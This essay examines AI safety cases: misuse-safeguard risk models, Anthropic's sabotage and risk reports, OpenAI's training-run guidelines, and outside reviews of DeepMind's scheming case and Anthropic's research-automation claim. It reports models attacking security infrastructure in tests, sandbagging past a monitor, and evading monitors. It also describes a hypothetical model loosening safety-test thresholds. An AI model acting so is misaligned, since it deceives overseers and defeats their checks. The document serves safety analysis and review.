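*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) builds a safety case around the effort needed to get past safeguards. A hypothetical developer has a red team try to get past them and estimates how much effort it takes. The developer then puts this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort reduces misuse. The goal is to show that the AI model with its safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold.

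A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Let A be the number of people per year who would seriously try to carry out a biological attack, q₀ the chance that each succeeds without the model, and q₁ the chance with the model's full help. Let s be the share who would get past the safeguards. The expected number of extra attacks per year is

A × s × (q₁ − q₀)

Suppose A is 20, q₀ is 0.01% and q₁ is 1%. With no safeguards, s is 1 and the result is about 0.2, or one extra attack every five years. The red team then finds that getting all the necessary answers takes 60 hours of skilled work, and the company estimates that only 5% of attackers have the skill and patience to do it. This lowers s to 0.05 and the result to about 0.01, or one extra attack a century.

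These numbers are invented, but they show where the argument is weak. The red team can measure the 60 hours but not the 5%, which has to come from studies of past attackers or from expert judgement. The final figure is proportional to that percentage, so if 20% of attackers would persist, the risk is four times as high.

The calculation also shows how hard it is to meet a strict limit with safeguards alone. The chat assistant in the earlier example had to add less than one in ten million per year to the probability of a biological attack. With these figures for attackers, s would have to be about one in two million, and no red team could show that. The company would need evidence that far fewer people would try, or that most would fail in the laboratory even with the model's help. An inability argument doesn't have this problem, because if the model adds nothing, q₁ equals q₀ and the result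 is zero.

### When the safeguards change or fail

The effort needed to get past safeguards can fall suddenly, because one person may find a jailbreak and post it for others to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* therefore has the developer keep estimating the risk after release. It gives the developer one month to notice a rise in risk and change the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the response time a real developer can conservatively achieve.

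How quickly a company fixes a jailbreak makes a large difference to the risk. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak that removes the 60-hour barrier, and attackers are equally active all year. If the company takes a month to fix it, the expected number of extra attacks that year rises from about 0.010 to 0.026. If it takes a day, the number rises by only about 5%. A company with mediocre filters and a fast response could therefore be safer than one with excellent filters and a slow response, though a patient attacker may collect answers while the jailbreak works and use them later.

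Several layers of safeguards help less than they seem to if they fail on the same requests. Suppose harmful requests get past the model's refusals 8.5% of the time and past a classifier 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 0.4% get past both. But if the wording that gets past the refusals also gets past the classifier, the figure could be as high as 5%. Testers can check how much the failures overlap by attacking the whole system as well as each layer separately.

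A safeguards case must also list every way to reach the model and give evidence that the safeguards run on each. Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later found the classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Most of those contractors were presumably doing ordinary work, so the harm was probably small or nil. But the gap lasted eleven months, and a red team that attacked only the public product could not have found it.

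### Arguing from what the model is inclined to do

Safeguards against bad users do not address a model that causes harm by itself. OpenAI required safeguards for both dangers before releasing Astra, and it pointed out that unauthorised actions by the model are a danger inside the company as well as after release. An inability argument covers both dangers, since a model that cannot hack cannot do so for a criminal or on its own initiative. Once the model can hack, the developer has to make a separate argument for each danger.

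One option for the model's own actions is Clymer and colleagues' trustworthiness argument, which rests on the model's dispositions. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024. In one, a developer would use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for signs of deliberate deception. In another, the developer would argue that nothing in training rewarded the model for scheming. Both described what a company might one day be able to show, and Anthropic did not present either as a finished case.

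A developer who cannot show that a model is trustworthy can argue instead that oversight would stop it before it did serious harm.

OpenAI's evidence about Astra's dispositions includes a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The company took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation in that incident and placed tempting targets nearby, so that a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action the model proposed, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

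The difference between 56% and zero is too large to be luck unless there were very few tests, so Astra almost certainly behaves better than Sol in this situation. It is much less certain how rare such behaviour is in Astra. A hundred tests with no attempts would still be consistent with a rate of 3%, which would be alarming in a model that runs millions of tasks. A test built around a known incident may also resemble what OpenAI trained Astra to avoid. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions after release, so it evidently did not want to depend on this evidence alone.

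### Anthropic's reports on misalignment risk

Anthropic has made the longest public attempts to argue from dispositions. In its policy, the company promised an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals once its models passed a certain threshold. In 2025, before any model had reached that threshold, it wrote such a case for practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) focus on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They conclude that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible".

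Two general claims support this conclusion. Bowman and colleagues are moderately confident that Opus 4 has no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and that it cannot reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected. They don't consider these claims sufficient, so they also go through the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one.

The structure is stronger than it looks, because either claim would provide a good deal of safety even if the other were false. If each had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, there would be only a 4% chance that both were wrong. The errors probably aren't independent, though, because a model that is good at avoiding detection could also hide its goals from the people testing it. A mistake about its abilities could therefore undermine both claims.

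Anthropic made this dependence explicit in its report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* sets out three claims:

1. Experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model all give reason to expect no dangerous goals.
2. An alignment assessment found no such goals, only limited misalignment that depends on context.
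3. The model is unable to undermine the assessment, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks.

The third claim is an inability argument, and the second depends on it. Suppose there is initially a 5% suspicion that a model has dangerous goals. An alignment assessment detects such a model 95% of the time if it cannot hide its goals and 10% of the time if it can, and never flags a model without dangerous goals. If there is a 5% chance that the model can hide its goals, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 0.5%. If that chance is 50%, the suspicion falls only to about 2.4%. If the model can certainly hide its goals, the suspicion falls only to about 4.5%, so the assessment is nearly useless. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how much of the reassurance from an alignment assessment depends on a capability limit.

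This limit is much narrower than the ones the companies gave up. A model might be able to write software exploits and still be too unreliable to keep up a deception through weeks of testing. A developer can therefore reasonably stop claiming that its model can't write exploits while still claiming that it can't sustain a deception, as long as it tests the second claim separately.

### The August 2026 report

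Anthropic published its second general *Risk Report* on 14 August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and covers models up to 15 July. A blog post on its security implications, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), compares its findings with those of February. The main ones are:

- The risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low. In February it was very low.
- The risk from AI that automates research and development is low, but the author of the blog post finds Anthropic less convinced of this than before, because models have saturated its best tests.
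- The risk from chemical and biological weapons that are already known was higher than Anthropic had thought, because of the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, though still no more than low.

The report also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which Anthropic has no plans to release. Outsiders could not have tested such a model or known to ask about it, yet the company's staff may give it more access to important systems than any customer would.

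As in the earlier reports, the argument about misalignment depends heavily on a capability limit, the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If the claim failed, Anthropic would have to put less trust in its behavioural tests, in what models write in their reasoning, and in the absence of known incidents, since a model skilled at deception could produce all three. The argument would then rest mostly on expectations about training and on security measures that work without the model's cooperation. Astra sandbagged without alerting a monitor, which suggests that developers may soon be unable to claim that strong covert capabilities are unlikely.

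METR and an internal Anthropic team both reviewed the 2025 pilot, with access to non-public evidence. They endorsed its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. Bowman and colleagues largely agree with the reviews. If reviewers agree with a conclusion but not with the reasons for it, their agreement must rest partly on something outside the argument, such as their own sense of how capable the model is. This may have been good enough for Opus 4, but it will be less helpful with a model whose abilities are harder to judge.

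In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz writes that he was at first sceptical of these reports and turned out to be wrong. He finds some of the new information in the August report rather alarming, but he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and did not expect Anthropic to reveal them all. His favourable view of the report assumes that the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which an outside reader cannot check.

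Anthropic (2025) dealt with part of this problem in the pilot. It removed some text because it could help people misuse AI or was commercially sensitive, but showed all of the removed text to METR and the internal team and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. METR could therefore object to a bad redaction, but not to something Anthropic had never written down.

A more basic limitation is that these documents are not quite safety cases. Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because they were describing the level of risk, not arguing that the company had achieved a level fixed in advance. This is honest and probably wise for a first attempt, but without a fixed level, no finding could make the argument fail. When the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low", readers learned that the danger had grown, but not whether it was now too great. A safety case would have had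 to set a limit and argue that "low" was still below it.

### Making the case before training continues

Most of the arguments so far concern a finished model. OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, address an earlier stage. They propose that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer cannot easily use an inability argument during training, because the run is meant to make the model more capable and nobody can test the result until it exists.

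卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documents should cover:

- **Alignment training.** People and automated tools check the training data and the graders that score the model's work. AI agents look for faulty tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and the team tracks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
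- **Containment.** The team secures both the sandbox and the infrastructure that hosts it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The system should catch the known types of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

After the training team has written its case, another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond. The report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024, except that the critic works for the company. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

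Giving each reviewer a veto is much stricter than requiring a majority vote. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it about 88% of the time, but a majority would spot it only half the time. However, three executives who read the same document and want the same model to succeed are unlikely to judge independently. The dissent report is useful partly because someone assigned to find reasons to say no presents them to all three executives.

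OpenAI also wants incentives to favour safety. The senior leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. The company should have a plan to pause every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. After a serious incident, researchers should find the cause by experiment, and the company should publish the findings and tell any third parties harmed as soon as possible.

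This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases neglect development. However, OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and accepts that safety cases for AI are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, a month after it had restarted its largest run. The guidelines also do not define how much risk is too much, so a reviewer with a veto has to use their own judgment, perhaps while an expensive run is on hold.

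By November, OpenAI was dividing its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company relies on sandboxes during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and on protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. Once a model passes a limit, the developer therefore has work to do at every stage, whereas an inability argument might have covered them all with one set of tests.

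### Counting the premises

The inability argument for a single harm had four premises: the harm requires some ability, the tests would have revealed it, the model did not show it, and nothing will supply it later. For the same harm, say a biological attack by someone using the company's chat assistant, a safeguards case needs roughly eight:

1. The company has identified every kind of help that an attacker would need from the model.
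2. The safeguards cover all of it.
3. The safeguards run wherever anyone can reach the model.
4. The red team was at least as good at getting past them as real attackers will be.
5. The effort that the red team measured would stop enough attackers.
6. The company will notice and close new gaps before many people use them.
7. Nobody will steal the weights.
8. The model will not cause the harm itself or help anyone evade the safeguards.

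If a developer is 95% sure of each premise and its doubts are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all eight are true, compared with 81% for the inability case. To get back to 81%, it would have to be about 97.5% sure of each. The number of premises depends on how finely someone divides the argument, but several of the additional ones are also harder to support, because they concern the behaviour of criminals, staff and the model itself, and the developer can test only some of this in advance.

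However, the premises of a safeguards case can be partly wrong without the safeguards failing completely. If 20% of attackers persist instead of 5%, the risk quadruples, but the safeguards still stop the other 80%. If a company relies only on the model's inability and is wrong about it, there may be nothing to stop attackers from using the ability.

A developer who is fairly sure that a model lacks an ability can therefore gain a lot by adding safeguards anyway. With the confidence levels above, both arguments would fail only about 6% of the time if their failures were independent. They are not fully independent, because an attack route that nobody thought of or a model that hides what it can do could defeat both arguments.

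## Checking a case: methods and two outside reviews

The people who write a safety case usually hope to conclude that the system is safe. They may have worked on the system for a year, and their company wants to use it, so they can easily overlook a weak step in the argument. Outsiders have checked published arguments about real models from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and both times they found the developer's evidence too weak to support its conclusion.

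### The Assurance 2.0 method

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby proposed for critical systems, gives reviewers a systematic way to check a case. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

Suppose a reviewer receives a safety case for Heron, the imaginary model that can break into a port's network but cannot control its cranes. The case's top claim is that Heron cannot help anyone shut the port. The reviewer first needs to know whether closing the port for an hour would count, or only for a week, and whether "Heron" means the bare model or also the tools and software that customers connect to it. If the company hasn't decided, the reviewer should send the case back, because nobody can say which test results would refute the claim.

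The reviewer then checks whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the top claim. Heron's sub-claims are that attackers must control the cranes and that Heron cannot control them. These do not establish the top claim, because a crane engineer could supply the missing skill. The company must either add and support a claim about the skills attackers already have, or narrow the top claim.

The next step is to list defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains the strict rule that Assurance 2.0 applies to them. Until someone refutes or otherwise deals with a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it in the tree. One open doubt about the crane test would therefore leave Heron's whole case unsupported, however good the rest was. This stops a company from offsetting a serious doubt with twenty minor reassurances.

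Before accepting a residual doubt, one that nobody has managed to remove, a company has to assess how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. This is hard for new kinds of attack. If the company promises to watch for them after release, the residual doubt is that it might miss one. To assess that risk, it would have to estimate the damage from an attack nobody has thought of yet.

When weighing evidence, the reviewer asks whether the same result would have been likely even if the claim were false. The reviewer can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the conclusion does not hold or that the company has not established it. In a counter-case for Heron, the reviewer might argue that an attacker could use the model to cut off the port's electricity without touching the cranes. A company that answers doubts one by one may not notice that several of them together describe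 a plausible attack, and a counter-case makes this harder to miss.

### Putting a probability on a case

After these checks, a reviewer may still want to know how confident to be in the conclusion. This confidence is easy to confuse with the probability stated in the conclusion itself. For example, a company might claim that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million, and be 80% confident in the argument for that claim. The company can often raise its confidence by making a weaker claim.

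*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies two ways of calculating confidence to part of the template for hacking risks. The claim is that a company would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The company must detect the attack within one day (60% likely, in the paper's illustrative figures), revise the safety case within the next five (90%), and switch off the model within one more (80%).

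The product method multiplies the probabilities, which gives about 43%. This is correct only if the three claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each claim is false and subtracts the total from one:

P(all true) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The three doubts add up to 70%, so confidence is at least 30% no matter how the claims are related. The full calculation also includes the side claims that connect the steps to each other and to their evidence. With these, the product falls to 20% and the sum-of-doubts bound falls to zero, so the bound gives the company no information.

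The three steps are probably not independent, because they may share a team and budget. Ignoring a shared doubt makes the company too pessimistic when several claims must all be true, but too optimistic, which is much more dangerous, when only one of two arguments needs to hold.

Suppose a company argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability and that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. Suppose also that each argument has a 10% chance of failing. The company may have overlooked an attack route that would defeat both.

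| How the doubts are related | Chance that both arguments hold | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% |
| 5% chance of an overlooked route that defeats both, other doubts independent | about 85% | about 5.3% |
| The overlooked route is the only doubt | 90% | 10% |

In the middle row, multiplying the two 10% figures would underestimate the danger by a factor of five. The correct method is to separate out the shared doubt, count it once, and multiply only the remaining doubts. This requires knowing what the doubts have in common, which is much harder than the arithmetic.

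Under both methods, adding a missing assumption to a case also lowers the calculated confidence, even though the case has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to adjust the figures to compensate, but the adjustment is subjective. They recommend these calculations mainly for less critical systems, which rules out using them as the main test of a case about mass deaths. The numbers are probably more useful for deciding what to work on. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence, the chance that they are right, and the work needed to resolve them.

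### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming by a model used inside the company, and its argument was short:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

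Stealth here means acting against the overseers' wishes without their noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and its ability to use that knowledge. If the first premise is true, the developer only needs to show that the model lacks one of the two.

Google DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing the model with an employee. Companies already oversee their staff, and this has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need comparable skill to do either.

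The evidence for the second premise came from tests that Google DeepMind published so that others could run them. In one stealth test, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, delete the traces and avoid detection. In another, it had to phrase prohibited material so that an automatic monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* considers these two tests the most informative. A longer test of strategic rule-breaking is less informative because a model could fail it through bad planning. A test of whether the model could sabotage a person's decisions may partly measure how persuasive the model is or how hurried the person is.

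The situational awareness evidence was narrow because nine of the eleven tests were similar. In each of the nine, the model had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. Suppose a model with situational awareness had a 50% chance of failing each kind of test. If all eleven tests were independent, it would fail all of them once in 2,048 tries. If the nine similar tests count as one, there are only three independent tests, and the model would fail all three once in eight tries.

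### Six outside reviewers

Six reviewers each worked on the case for about a day a week over three months, about four person-months in total. Robin Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the paper. The team had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

Several of their findings concern what the case was about:

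- **The harm.** Google DeepMind never defined "severe harm" in the case, and wrote elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
- **The setting.** The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Chrome.
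- **The system.** The reviewers drew up their own model of the deployed system, with eleven components such as memory, access controls and human reviewers. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself.
- **The period.** The case extended to "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable sign by which anyone could tell that it had expired.

Google DeepMind has a point that society should decide how much harm is acceptable, but a company still has to say which harms its claim covers. The validity period is a more serious problem, because the case relied on the model lacking some abilities that the company was working to improve. An assistant that understands its situation and can plan creatively is more useful, but also better able to scheme. The four-month period was also short, since the reviewers would have finished with about a month left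 even if they had started on the first day.

The top claim was also too broad, because it ruled out severe harm of any kind while the paper's argument covered only harm through scheming. A model that wrecked a service by mistake would refute the claim. The reviewers recommend limiting it to harm through scheming.

The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not very stealthy at the tasks Google DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use, where it might have tools, memory and more time. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. A system can also get this awareness from its surroundings, for example if an employee pastes a description of the monitoring into a prompt.

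### Do two accidents refute the claim?

The reviewers dispute Google DeepMind's claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Their main counter-examples are the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures, in which people under ordinary oversight caused very large losses without stealth. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, and Knight Capital's software sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

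The CrowdStrike incident refutes that claim as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but it still shows how quickly one bad release can do damage once it gets past ordinary checks.

However, both events were accidents, and Google DeepMind was worried about deliberate sabotage. Companies release huge numbers of updates, and very few cause disasters. A saboteur would need some stealth to reach a system that mattered, make a change that looked normal, and perhaps escape blame in order to try again. But a saboteur has to get past only the checks that actually exist, so the accidents show that the required skill may be well below that of a top human, though not that a clumsy schemer would succeed.

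This breaks the argument as Google DeepMind presented it. The tests were meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was less capable of stealth than top humans, so if a lower level would be enough, the model might have it. The argument could be repaired with evidence that the lower level is the right threshold and tests showing that the model falls short of it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also describes a route to harm that may need little stealth. A model that writes code for the company's safety tests could slightly loosen a scoring threshold, or make a security scanner skip certain files. Staff might miss this because they review so much AI-written code. Months later, a stronger model could pass the weakened tests. The reviewers rated the plausibility of such routes as low to moderate, but rising.

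Google DeepMind had already raised many of the same doubts. It acknowledged in its paper that an AI may work too fast for human oversight, have more opportunities than an employee, and face weaker supervision because thorough checking is expensive. It also acknowledged that its tests might underestimate the model and that it had few human results for comparison. The company still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

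Some of the reviewers' criticism depends on the purpose of the safety case. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision. It would be unfair to expect a full record of hazards from a research paper, but the gap between the accidents and the first premise would exist either way. The reviewers also praised the paper as unusually explicit and thought its weaknesses reflected the state of the field.

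The reviewers had many of their concerns when they first read the paper, before the structured analysis. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A company could therefore probably get much of the benefit by having a few experienced people read the case in the first week, and do the longer analysis only if the case passes that reading.

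### Anthropic's claim about automated research

The second review concerned the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. If AI could automate research in areas such as weapons or AI itself, progress might become fast enough to upset the balance of power or leave people unable to control the result. Anthropic rated the risk as very low because the model was not close to automating this work.

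The company compared the model with an entry-level researcher. Its evidence was as follows:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software engineering problems | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set | 0.613, above the rule-out mark of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None" thought it met the threshold |
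| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

A score below 0.6 on the second set would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The model scored slightly higher, so the test could not rule this out, though it did not prove a match either. The first set had the same problem, so the argument relied mainly on the survey.

The survey asked staff whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in how Anthropic used the survey.

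The most damaging problem was the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic would have received the most reassuring result possible. METR recommends adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody followed up with the other 11 in the same way, although some of them may have misunderstood the question too. Checking only the alarming answers can remove errors in one direction and leave errors in the other. METR saw no sign in Anthropic's summaries that staff had felt strong pressure, but it had not seen the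 conversations.

One of the five never directly said that the model fell below the threshold. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question. METR considered this a significant fault in the original report.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff were told in the survey that it would help determine whether Anthropic could rule out a higher risk level. A heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both the wording and the small number of respondents minor issues.

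METR doubts that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, and if so, even a well-worded survey would have had a basic weakness. Answers to another question support this doubt, as staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Differences between jobs must explain some of this range, but it is so wide that some people were probably guessing. The question about researchers was even harder, because it asked staff to imagine tools that nobody had built.

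### Why METR agreed anyway

METR also challenged the reasoning around the survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that a model unable to automate AI research could not automate research in those fields either. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an argument for it. Later events give some support to that caution, since they suggest that dangerous hacking ability may arrive before the ability to automate AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached OpenAI's top threshold for hacking. In November, METR still thought a newer Anthropic model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

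Another gap was the assumption that only full automation matters. Progress could become dangerously fast even if people still choose the direction of research while AI writes all the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was reporting signs by August that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating.

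METR writes that, with only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

The lack of reported breakthroughs is good evidence about fields in which outsiders would hear of one. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a company that had automated its own laboratory might not announce it. METR's own tests provide some of the missing evidence. But neither kind of evidence can justify Anthropic's original decision to release the model, because Anthropic had neither at the time. A company can be right about the risk and still lack adequate reasons for a release, and the same reasoning might lead it to release a dangerous model next time.

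The review did improve the report. Anthropic planned to correct its account of the missing answer and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, and METR then produced a second version. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report.

METR saw much more than Google DeepMind's reviewers did. It had a non-public supplement that included the survey questions and an internal review of the report, and it could ask Anthropic's staff questions on Slack. In return, Anthropic could remove sensitive information and had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic used neither power, and METR could have disclosed any redactions. Still, METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, and not a veto.

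### False confidence

A flawed safety case can be worse than none if people trust it and stop looking for danger. The usual example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Writing the aircraft's safety case had been an opportunity to find the design faults that caused the fire, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

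The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks this problem is built into the method. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. She wants them to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Greenblatt similarly expects AI researchers to think less clearly if their job is to argue that a model is safe.

Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long known about this failure, which they call "paper safety", and that a proper case grows out of a search for hazards that starts early in development, before the engineers have a finished product to defend. This answers the complaint about paperwork well, but it only partly answers Leveson, because a team that has spent two years looking for hazards may be even more convinced that it has found them all.

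Another response is to accept that the authors will be biased and have someone else argue against them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this to a court, where a defence lawyer can argue one-sidedly because a prosecutor does the same. Colleagues outside the team would challenge the case first, followed by external reviewers. In one missile defence project, an outside review found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the fact that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Google DeepMind's reviewers similarly followed Leveson's advice and began by trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy. The dissent report that OpenAI wants for its training runs gives this role to an employee.

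Counter-cases help because critics have to build their own argument as well as attack the original. The reviewers of the scheming case wrote three. In the first, they argued that behavioural tests cannot by themselves show that a dangerous ability is absent, especially if the model may be sandbagging. In the second, they doubted that human oversight works as well on fast, prolific AI systems as on employees. In the third, they argued that product tests are not enough without evidence about the organisation that built the product, as in aviation and nuclear power. They did not try to prove that a disaster would happen, which would have been much harder.

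Independent review can fail too. The inquiry found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser, QinetiQ, had not done its job properly. The comparison with a court also makes outside review of AI companies look stricter than it is. A prosecutor doesn't need the defendant's permission to publish, and a trial comes before the verdict. Google DeepMind's reviewers published about a year after the case they examined, and METR began its review a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

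Outside review also remains largely the company's choice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, may request an external review of its risk reports. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and urged it to do so next time. METR later reviewed one section of the report.

Nobody has shown by experiment that safety cases make AI safer, and neither review stopped a release. But METR could question the survey, and the other team could question the premise about stealth, because the companies had published their arguments. METR also needed private access, because it learned of the miscounted answer from its correspondence with Anthropic, not from the published report. Safety cases are therefore likely to reduce false confidence when critics can read them and question their authors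 before a decision, but to increase it when executives read only the top claim.

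## What regulators require and the expertise they need

The operator of a British nuclear plant has to satisfy inspectors about its safety case before it starts a reactor. No AI company in Europe, the US or Britain has to do the same before it releases a model. The EU comes closest, because it now asks developers of the most capable models to explain in writing why the risks are acceptable.

### The European model report

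The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. They can show they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

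The Code's chapter on safety and security covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, a company defines measurable tiers, mostly in terms of what models can do, and states which tiers it would accept. It also forecasts when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far. It then writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

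The main requirements match parts of a safety case quite closely. The last column applies them to Heron, the imaginary model that can break into a port's network but cannot control its cranes.

| What the company must supply | Part of a safety case | What an inspector could ask about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | The definition of "safe enough" | What yearly chance of a week-long closure would be acceptable? |
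| Reasons for proceeding | The argument | Why is failure with the cranes reassuring if a crane engineer could use Heron? |
| Conditions under which the reasons would cease to hold | Defeaters and the validity period | What if someone releases a separate tool that controls cranes? |
| Safety margins | The distance below the capability threshold | How much of the margin is for poor elicitation, and how much for progress? |
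| Forecasts | The growth rate | Does the forecast use the trend since 2019 or since 2024? |

A company that answered such questions well would have written most of a safety case. But the Code lets the company choose its own acceptance criteria, and the company doesn't need anyone's permission to proceed. The AI Office normally receives the report when the model is released, but sometimes it gets only an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. If the weights are already public, an inspector who finds a fatal flaw in the report can do very little about it.

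Companies also have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. That interval is about right if ability doubles every four months, but too long if AI is speeding up AI research.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, up to withdrawing a model from the European market, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The Commission can also fine a company 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Companies may answer questions early to avoid the use of these powers. The Office still has to notice a problem first, which depends on whether its staff can tell a good model report from a bad one.

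### State laws in the US

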